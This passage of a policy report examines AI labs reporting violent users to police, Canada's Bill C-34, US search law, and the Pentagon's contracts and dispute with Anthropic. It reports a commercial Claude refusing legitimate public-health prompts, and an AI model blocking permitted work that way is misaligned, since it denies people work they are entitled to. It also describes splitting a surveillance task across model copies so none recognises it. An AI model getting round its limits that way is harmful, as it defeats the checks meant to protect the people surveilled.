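OpenAI changed how it dealt with the police within days of meeting with ministers. The ministers had no statute to enforce, and Canadian privacy law does not require companies to report threatening behaviour. But Solomon said he would hear OpenAI's proposals before turning to legislation, so the company made its promises knowing that a law might follow. Eby still wanted a law, arguing that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and calling for a national minimum that would bind all of them.

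In June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would regulate chatbots as well as social networks. A chatbot company would have to publish a safety plan with its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of a risk of death or serious bodily harm, and statistics on the notifications it had made, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). The bill would not require a lab to report a user who seemed to be planning violence, and a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

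According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP. The bill would also require a chatbot to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

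In practice, the guidelines could matter more than the lack of a duty to report. A lab that ignored them would have to explain itself to a regulator that can impose large penalties, and to the public if another user killed someone. Geist, a Canadian law professor, told the parliamentary committee studying the bill that he was concerned about how many issues it leaves to later regulation (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

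British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Attorney General Niki Sharma has since asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Prime Minister Mark Carney replied in September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law.

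By 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Labs in Canada therefore still have no general duty to report planned violence, and the bill as drafted would not create one.

### Why most alarms are false

Whatever the law says, a lab has to find a few dangerous people among very many harmless ones. To see how hard this is, suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Suppose also that its classifier catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else, which would be remarkably accurate for a judgement about human intentions.

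The classifier finds 99 of the 100 planners, but it also flags about 100,000 innocent people, or 0.01% of a billion. Only about one flagged user in a thousand is a planner, even though the classifier is right about almost every user. This happens because planners are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Human reviewers then have to sort these 100,099 users. Reading the conversations is manageable, since at 15 minutes per user it would take about a dozen people a year. Judging who is a planner is much harder, because the innocent users flagged are the ones whose words most resemble a planner's, such as crime novelists, people obsessed with past massacres and angry teenagers who will never hurt anyone. The table shows what happens as reviewers get better at dismissing false alarms, assuming they refer 90% of the flagged planners.

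| Innocent flagged users whom reviewers wrongly refer | Innocent people referred | Planners referred | Share of referrals that are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 89 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 89 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 89 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 89 | 90% |

The reviewers would have to dismiss about 99.9% of the false alarms, while keeping nearly all the true ones, for even half the referrals to concern real planners. The example also understates the number of false alarms by checking each user only once. If the classifier checked everyone daily and its errors were independent, it would raise 36.5 million false alarms a year. Real errors would be more repetitive, since the same novelist would trigger it repeatedly, but the total would still exceed 100,000.

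In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made referrals at a rate of more than 800 a year. If the number of flags is many times larger, its reviewers and leaders must already dismiss most of the cases they see. To judge whether they dismiss the right ones, outsiders would need to know how many referrals led the police to a credible threat, and how many banned users whom OpenAI did not refer later committed serious violence. The police hold much of this information, so OpenAI could not publish it alone.

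### Arguments over the threshold

People who want labs to report more can point out that a lab's reviewer sees a few days of violent fantasy, while a police officer may be able to check whether the user owns a gun, has threatened a classmate or has come to the attention of the police before. A conversation that falls short of "credible and imminent" on its own might look very different next to those records. If a lab must be confident before it calls the police, the decision is therefore made by people with less context than the police have.

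Missing a planned massacre would also do far more harm than visiting an innocent person. In the second row of the table, the police would visit about 11 innocent people for every planner they found. Many people would accept that if the visits were calm and brief and some of them prevented a massacre. American law already expects some professionals to act on a danger before it is certain. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But a therapist has met the patient and usually knows far more about them than a reviewer knows about a ChatGPT user.

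OpenAI defended its higher threshold by saying that alerting the authorities more widely could cause unintended harm, The Standard reported. A visit from armed officers can end in death, especially when the person is in a mental health crisis. A referral may also leave a police record that outlasts the suspicion. People who have violent thoughts they do not want to act on may stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have urged them to get help. People determined to plan violence can avoid the lab by running a model themselves.

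Another objection came from Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group. He argued in an Epoch Times opinion article that the bill's vague duties and heavy penalties would push companies to monitor more conversations and pass false alarms to the police, giving them private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. The bill does create that incentive, but Neilson may overstate how much human monitoring it requires. A model can end a violent conversation and suggest a crisis line without anyone at the company reading the messages, even in a private mode like WhatsApp's.

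The Tumbler Ridge case supports lowering the threshold for referral much more clearly than it supports wider scanning. The classifier flagged the conversation, and employees who read it were concerned enough to argue about it. The company could have referred every case that seriously divided its reviewers without flagging any more users. Such cases are presumably a tiny fraction of all flags, so referring them would create far fewer false alarms than making the classifier more sensitive.

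The case for a common rule is also stronger than the case for any particular threshold. A lab that sets its own standard has reason to report too little, because referrals alarm customers. After a disaster it also has reason to report too much, because nobody sues over police visits that find nothing. Published criteria would at least let users know what to expect, and the Canadian bill would provide for publication, but only by companies that have criteria.

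### When a company's search counts as the government's

In the United States, a lab can legally scan its users' conversations partly because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. A company that searches its own systems for its own reasons needs no warrant. If it reports what it found, the police can generally look at the same material without a warrant, because the company's search has already exposed it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), where delivery company employees had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder.

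The Constitution limits a company's searches if the company acts as the government's agent, since the government cannot avoid those limits by having somebody else do the searching. To decide whether a company is an agent, courts look at whether officials knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the police or had purposes of its own. A lab that scans chats to keep its product safe and avoid bad publicity has purposes of its own.

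Official pressure can bring a private company's search under the Fourth Amendment even without an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test staff for drugs after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered the optional tests too, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results.

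The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by separating reporting from searching. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs a national tip line and passes reports to the police. Large providers that knowingly fail to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation. But the statute states that it does not require any provider to monitor users or search for such material. Courts have cited that provision when ruling that companies which scan voluntarily are not government agents.

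*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) showed a limit of this protection. AOL, an internet company, compared the *hash* of each email attachment, a short digital fingerprint, with the hashes of images its staff had already identified as child abuse. The filter matched one of four images that Walter Ackerman had attached to an email. AOL closed his account and sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it without a warrant and looked at all four images.

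The federal appeals court in Denver held that this was a government search. Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion before joining the Supreme Court, reasoned that NCMEC was a governmental body, or at least the government's agent. Federal law required it to run the tip line and gave it powers that private citizens lack, including permission to handle illegal images. The analyst had also gone further than AOL, which had identified one image without opening the email. Ackerman's conviction still stood, because a later ruling found that the investigators had relied in good faith on NCMEC appearing to be private.

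In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning to hold that a police officer needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had looked at. Some other appeals courts disagree, but the decision binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. If it extends to chats, human review matters legally as well as practically. The police could read without a warrant the passages that a lab's reviewer had already read, but might need one for a conversation that only a classifier had flagged.

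If Congress ordered labs to scan every conversation for signs of planned violence, the labs would be searching on the government's behalf, without a warrant or suspicion of any particular user. A defendant could ask the court to exclude the flagged chat and everything the police had found because of it. Courts allow some searches without individual suspicion, such as airport screening, but rarely when the main purpose is to gather evidence of crime. The first prosecutions might survive, because courts often admit evidence that officers gathered under a statute they reasonably thought valid. Later prosecutions would be at much greater risk. The mandate could therefore undermine cases that voluntary scanning would have supported.

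A duty to report only what reviewers already know would be safer, because the company would still decide whether to search. An American version of Eby's national threshold may not be able to require more than this. But a company could then reduce its duties by searching less. Apple, which does relatively little scanning, made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Meta's services made more than 30 million.

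Close contact with the police does not by itself make a lab the government's agent. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered Yahoo's investigation of users who bought sexual abuse of children in the Philippines. Yahoo had reported its findings and met federal agents several times, but the court accepted that Yahoo was also protecting its own business. If OpenAI set up direct contacts with police in the United States like those it has in Canada, they would probably pass the same test. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI was not the government's agent if officials wrote the classifier's criteria, supplied lists of suspicious phrases or threatened penalties for finding too little.

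Canada has its own protection against unreasonable searches, in section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects Charter rights, lists section 8 among the rights the bill engages. An American ruling would not determine how Canadian judges treat a company that reports a user under the Commission's guidelines.

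In the United States, the police benefit if a lab keeps some independence from them, because a guilty defendant could go free if officials direct the lab's monitoring. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found in a 2024 report on NCMEC's tip line that the organisation avoided telling platforms what to look for, partly because it feared turning them into government agents. This makes the platforms' reports less useful, since the people who best know which details investigators need have to be careful about asking for them. But the legal risk also gives a lab a good argument against an official who wants to direct its monitoring.

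### Child-safety reports

Reports of child abuse material far outnumber the referrals that attract political attention. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. It had sent 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, so the number rose about 79-fold in one year and another 69% the next.

Most of this growth probably has causes other than a rise in abuse. ChatGPT gained many users, more of its features accepted uploaded images, and OpenAI said it had invested in reviewing and reporting more material. Better detection also produces more reports even if users' behavior does not change. The figures do not show how many offenders the reports identified. Grossman and colleagues found that the police could not keep up with the tips they received or easily tell which were urgent.

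In the same six months, OpenAI filed about 160 child-safety reports for every government request for user data it received. The comparison is rough, because a report may concern a single image while a request may cover several accounts. Still, most cases in which OpenAI passes information about users towards the police now begin with its own monitoring.

Child-abuse reporting is a poor model for reporting planned violence. Images of abuse are illegal in themselves, and software can recognise known ones from their hashes with very few mistakes, whereas violent words are usually legal and there is no database of known plans to match them against. Even with images, errors can be serious. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had flagged photographs a father took of his son's swollen genitals to show a doctor. The San Francisco police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused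 to restore his account.

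## Who sets a model's limits in government contracts

When a military analyst uses a model on a classified network, the lab that supplied it may know almost nothing about what the analyst asks the model to do. The lab has to rely on whatever limits it arranged before deployment.

Much of the public evidence about these limits comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal court in California ruled against the designation in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The California ruling also describes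 how Claude runs inside military systems, based on facts the government did not dispute (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

### Where a lab can place a limit

A lab can limit a government user through its usage policy, the contract, the model's training, filters that check prompts and answers, and its own staff on site.

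| Layer | Who can change it | What the lab can see on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The lab drafts it, but the customer can refuse to buy on those terms | Nothing directly |
| Contract | Both parties, by agreement | Whatever access or reporting the contract gives it |
| Trained behaviour | The lab, by training a new model that the government then decides whether to install | Nothing, unless it also has access to prompts or logs |
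| Filters | Whoever runs them, or whoever can order changes to them | Nothing in Anthropic's case, though OpenAI says it can verify that its limits hold |
| Staff on site | The lab chooses them, and the government grants their clearances | What their clearances and assignments let them see |

Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these exclusions and could not read the defence department's prompts. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it could influence military use of its models only before deployment.

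A lab in this position learns of a breach only if somebody tells it, and asking can be risky. An Anthropic executive once asked a company that had supplied software for a military operation about Claude's use in it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, cited the episode as a sign of Anthropic's hostility, although Anthropic had already told the department that it didn't object to the use.

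If a lab discovers misuse, the contract gives it a legal remedy. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. Termination would be a drastic response to a single misuse, and the department might dispute that it had broken them. Anthropic's position was more indirect, because the department used Claude through other companies' platforms and it was those companies that agreed to the usage policy.

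Training can enforce a lab's limits even when nobody from the lab is watching, because the model itself declines the request. But it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, to handle classified material that the ordinary model might refuse.

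The government also influences training, because it tests each new model before approving it and can reject one that refuses too much. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the department had begun to deploy "military-tuned" versions of leading models.

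A model also sees only the task it is given. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* points out that an agency could divide a surveillance programme among many copies of a model. One copy might clean up a list of coordinates while another summarises web pages, and neither would have enough context to recognise that it was helping with surveillance.

Filters can catch some patterns that don't show up in a single conversation, but only if the lab controls the filters or at least sees their results. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. OpenAI says it runs its own filters for the Pentagon and can update them. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with Google, which reportedly agreed to adjust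 its filters at the government's request. If both accounts are right, filters are one of OpenAI's strongest protections and one of Google's weakest.

OpenAI's staff with security clearances could know the most, since an engineer who works beside analysts may understand what a project is for. But the department decides which projects they join, and they would risk their careers, and possibly prosecution, if they exposed a classified programme. A national security lawyer consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous critique, doubted that the department would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive work.

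### The terms on record

Anthropic's two exclusions were narrower than much of the public argument suggested. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. Amodei accepted that even fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might one day be critical for defence, but objected that current models were too unreliable for them.

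The exclusions became a problem in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two exclusions. According to press accounts collected by Understanding AI, the Pentagon at one point offered to respect both exclusions with qualifiers such as "as appropriate", and later agreed to drop them.

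The talks broke down over bulk data about Americans. On the last day, Anthropic offered to allow work under FISA if the department did not use Claude for mass surveillance using commercially acquired data, according to the timeline in thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. Michael claimed that Anthropic's wording would have stopped the department's employees from searching LinkedIn or using public databases to recruit. He may have exaggerated, but a clause that bars software from compiling profiles of Americans could also prohibit some ordinary background research.

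OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February 2026 and published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording was weaker, allowing "all lawful purposes" and barring the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but not monitoring with constraints.

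After a public backlash, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March the company announced an amendment. Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The department understood this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with personal data it had bought. By 3 March the two sides had agreed on the text but not signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

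OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This assurance appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the contract language it published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is binding.

Google agreed terms with the Pentagon in April. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the contract describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and says the department "should not" use it for these purposes. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for a binding prohibition. The qualifier about oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case having an analyst review the model's results might satisfy it.

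The War Department's announcement of its May agreements with eight companies, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, refers to "lawful operational use" and lists no exclusions. The contracts may still have some, since OpenAI and Google were among the eight. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's. Oracle (2026) announced its deal as one for "lawful use", with no further limits. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue to obtain military contract records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

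### What "lawful" allows: the case of bought data

Suppose a military analyst has bought a dataset of phone locations and browsing histories from several million Americans. The analyst asks a model to find everyone who attended certain protests, infer their political views from what they read, and identify their organisers. No company has received a court order, and no judge has reviewed the request.

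The military has bought data like this before. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists several reported purchases. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from phones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military also reportedly bought access to an internet traffic database that grew by more than 100 billion records a day.

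Older software could already combine such datasets by matching names or telephone numbers. A language model can also read unsorted posts, transcripts and reports, guess their authors' politics and link an anonymous account to a real person. This removes much of the labour that once limited how many people an agency could examine. The model can also be wrong, and an analyst who fears missing a threat may accept a false match.

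These are the main rules that bear on the analyst's request.

| Rule | Effect on buying and analysing the data | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Requires a warrant to compel a company to supply location records, but agencies say this does not cover purchases | Courts, through interpretation |
| Stored Communications Act | Restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but does not cover most data brokers | Congress |
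| FISA | Governs wiretaps and other forms of surveillance, but generally not purchases | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 and the department's procedures | Require an authorised intelligence purpose and limit the handling of Americans' information | The President and, for the procedures, the department with the Attorney General's approval |
| 2024 framework for commercially available information | Calls for extra safeguards on sensitive data, but leaves each agency to decide which data qualify | The executive branch |
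| Posse Comitatus Act | Restricts the military's role in civilian law enforcement, but does not generally bar intelligence analysis | Congress |

After *Chatrie*, taking two hours of a robbery suspect's location history from Google counts as a Fourth Amendment search, but an agency that buys months of data about millions of people maintains that it needs no warrant. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such purchases. The government argues that it is buying what any company could buy. That argument is reasonable for a telephone directory but much less so for a record of who visits a psychiatrist.

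The executive order requires the analyst to have a purpose such as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Wanting to identify the administration's critics would not qualify, but a suspected link between the protesters and a foreign group might. Just Security argues that the Trump administration has broadened this justification by designating more foreign groups as terrorist organisations. During the Vietnam War, an army intelligence programme kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, many of them involved in civil rights and anti-war groups.

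OpenAI initially denied that its contract allowed this kind of analysis. Asked whether the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models on commercially available data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, replied that the department "has no legal authority to do this". Michael likewise said that spying on Americans' domestic communications, including through commercial collection, would be unlawful.

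Critics answered by citing a memo, made public in 2021, in which the DIA told Congress that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. The critics have the stronger case on whether the department has claimed such authority. Michael's statement may still be sincere, because officials can regard buying data for foreign intelligence as different from spying on Americans. A contract that requires only compliance with the law leaves the definition of such spying to the department's lawyers.

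The March amendment improved OpenAI's contract considerably because it names purchased data and forbids deliberate tracking. The analyst's search for protesters would be hard to reconcile with that wording. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had thought the first version left legitimate questions open. He said the update addressed them, but added that people's safety should not depend on trusting either the labs or the intelligence agencies, TechRadar reported.

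The EFF remained unconvinced because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The government has long described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental to the surveillance of foreigners. If the analyst asked for foreign agents instead of protesters, the model would still have to examine millions of Americans to find them, and the department could call that incidental too. The assurance about intelligence agencies would not necessarily help either. Altman's post, quoted in The Intercept (2026), named the NSA as an example, so the assurance presumably covers the DIA. But it may not cover Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data, because that is a military command rather than an intelligence agency.

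Anthropic's exclusion would probably also forbid the search for protesters, although Anthropic could not have detected it. The exclusion would not cover a search of the same data for one named suspect, because surveillance of a single person is not mass surveillance.

### When the agency rewrites its own rules

Several of the limits in these contracts depend on rules that the government can change without Congress. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change would not widen what the department may do with OpenAI's models.

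The published wording only partly supports this. Astral Codex Ten's contributors noted that the main clause permits all lawful purposes under "applicable law", with no date, and a lawyer they consulted thought a court would normally read that as the law in force when the department acts. The extracts do date one rule, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, to 25 January 2023, but only in a requirement to test such systems. The separate limit on directing weapons depends on undated "Department policy".

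Even the present directive leaves much to the department's discretion. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. OpenAI's other safeguard is to run its models only in the cloud, since it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. The critics replied that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, much as a human pilot does. Today's large models are poorly suited to that work, so this weakness in the safeguard matters more for future systems.

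The government can withdraw safeguards that a company relies on. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with the safeguards that accompanied it. The replacement requires respect for civil liberties and privacy law but leaves the details to a framework due in September. The contract extracts OpenAI has published do not cite the old memorandum, so its contract may be unaffected, but a company that relied on those safeguards would have lost them within a few months.

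A lab could reduce this risk by copying the full text of the current rule into the contract, or by stating that the stricter version applies if the rule changes. The department would have reason to object, because it might then have to follow different versions of the same rule for different suppliers.

### People outside the United States

The surveillance exclusions protect Americans, and European commentators have criticised this limit. OpenAI's amendment refers to "U.S. persons and nationals", Anthropic's exclusion concerns mass surveillance of Americans, and Google's covers only domestic surveillance. If the analyst had bought data on several million people in Germany, none of the three would clearly apply. American law broadly permits surveillance of foreigners in their own countries.

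The distinction has a practical basis, since intelligence agencies exist largely to watch foreign governments and armed groups, and a lab that refused all such work would have little to offer them. But Amodei describes a danger that does not depend on citizenship, in which software combines scattered purchases into a picture of someone's whole life. A lab could accept foreign intelligence work aimed at particular targets and still refuse to profile a foreign population, though none of the published terms separates the two.

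The limits on autonomous weapons can protect anyone a weapon might hit, including American soldiers and foreign civilians, but only if someone can find out how the military used a model. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, called civilians in conflict zones among "the biggest losers" because technical and official secrecy would make the effects of military AI very hard to study.

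### Who should decide

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued that decisions about the armed forces belong to the President and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". A commander also needs to know in advance that a tool will work. If eight suppliers each wrote their own limits, a task permitted on one model might be forbidden on another.

Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael's best evidence to the contrary was a meeting in December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. Commanders know in advance what a fixed exclusion rules out, but such a call would give an executive a say in an operation already under way. The court found no evidence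 that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

Refusing to sell a product for a particular use is different from vetoing a military decision, because the customer can go elsewhere. This distinction would be weaker if only one lab had a good enough model, since its refusal might then work as a veto in practice. Defence officials had called Claude "far and away the best" model, according to Anthropic's brief. But by September the department expected to move all its classified work off Claude within weeks, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal made things harder for the department without preventing it from acting.

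The two exclusions also rest on different kinds of authority. Anthropic knows more than the department about how often Claude makes mistakes, so its warning about autonomous weapons resembles a manufacturer's refusal to certify a part for a load it can't bear. Whether the government should analyse Americans' purchased data is mainly a political question, and a lab's engineers have no special authority on it beyond their knowledge of what the model can do. Hegseth's objection is therefore stronger against the surveillance exclusion.

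But elected officials have not clearly decided that question. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to stop agencies from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took up the bill. When the department insists on all lawful uses, it relies partly on its own reading of the law where Congress has left a gap. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom thezvi quotes, also warns against treating democratic control and government control as the same thing.

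The government's past interpretations of surveillance law give a supplier some reason for caution. Before Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, officials had persuaded the FISA court that nearly every American's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. A company that promised in 2012 to support any lawful use would have committed itself to supporting that programme without knowing it existed. Understanding AI adds, however, that many officials saw the programme as a reasonable compromise because the court had approved it and congressional leaders knew about it.

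In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier side with neither party. They argue that the Pentagon will seek the most capable weapons the law allows and that a company will seek customers' confidence. They call Amodei's stand "primarily posturing", since a reputation for ethics has commercial value when rival models perform about equally well, and they note that Anthropic had already chosen to work with the department and with the surveillance company Palantir. The public should therefore not depend on the exclusions, because a company could drop a limit once it stopped being good for business. But the commercial benefit does not show that the exclusions were mistaken, since a lab can sincerely hold a principle and also profit from it.

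Sanders and Schneier also point out that the department has deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it can run without their makers' involvement. Even if every American lab adopted Anthropic's exclusions, an analyst could use one of these models to process the purchased data. Sanders and Schneier want Congress to restrict the military's conduct directly and to strengthen the legal protections around government procurement. Amodei has also said that limiting domestic mass surveillance is ultimately Congress's job. A law that barred the purchases would apply whichever model the analyst used. Congress could enact such a ban through the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, one of several pending bills on the subject.

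## What refusing the government can cost a lab

Anthropic kept its two exclusions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, so the company seems to have accepted that loss in advance. But the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and every company that does business with the armed forces. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

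### From contract to blacklist

Anthropic was a trusted supplier before the dispute. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared it for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no record that the department had identified a supply chain risk in the company before March 2026.

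The department asked Anthropic to drop its exclusions that autumn. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might force it to supply Claude without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

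Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and also barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

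The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo that Michael, the department's negotiator, completed on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language, but they did not reach a deal. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days.

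Several civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's order. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures she had power to review, but she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

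In September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, which set different tests and cover different purchases.

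Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code dates from 2010, when Congress feared that global supply chains had left military computer systems open to attack. It applies when an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Such systems include those used for intelligence and for commanding forces. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to committees in Congress. The designation keeps a company out of purchases for these systems, as a contractor or subcontractor, but does not bind other agencies.

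Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. It includes information technology outside national security systems. The head of any agency can use this power, but only for that agency's own purchases. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the decision. An agency can act first if it finds an urgent national security need, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

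A supplier also goes to a different court under each law. A company excluded under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic brought its other challenges to Judge Lin.

| Measure | Legal test | Whom it bound | Position in late November 2026 |
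|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | The order cited no statute | Every federal agency | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | None, since the government conceded that no statute authorised it | Every company doing business with the military, even in unrelated work | Lin struck it down |
| Section 3252 designation | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The Pentagon and its contractors, in purchases for those systems | Lin struck it down |
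| Section 4713 designation | Any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product | The Pentagon, and its contractors when they work on defence contracts | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The ruling in California

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She first found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for a penalty, the government must prove it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. The government argued that it would have, because it had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not to anything the company said in public.

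Lin rejected this partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised its work, and Hegseth raised the designation only after the argument reached the press. Michael's memo also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government also told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If that was the risk, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed it.

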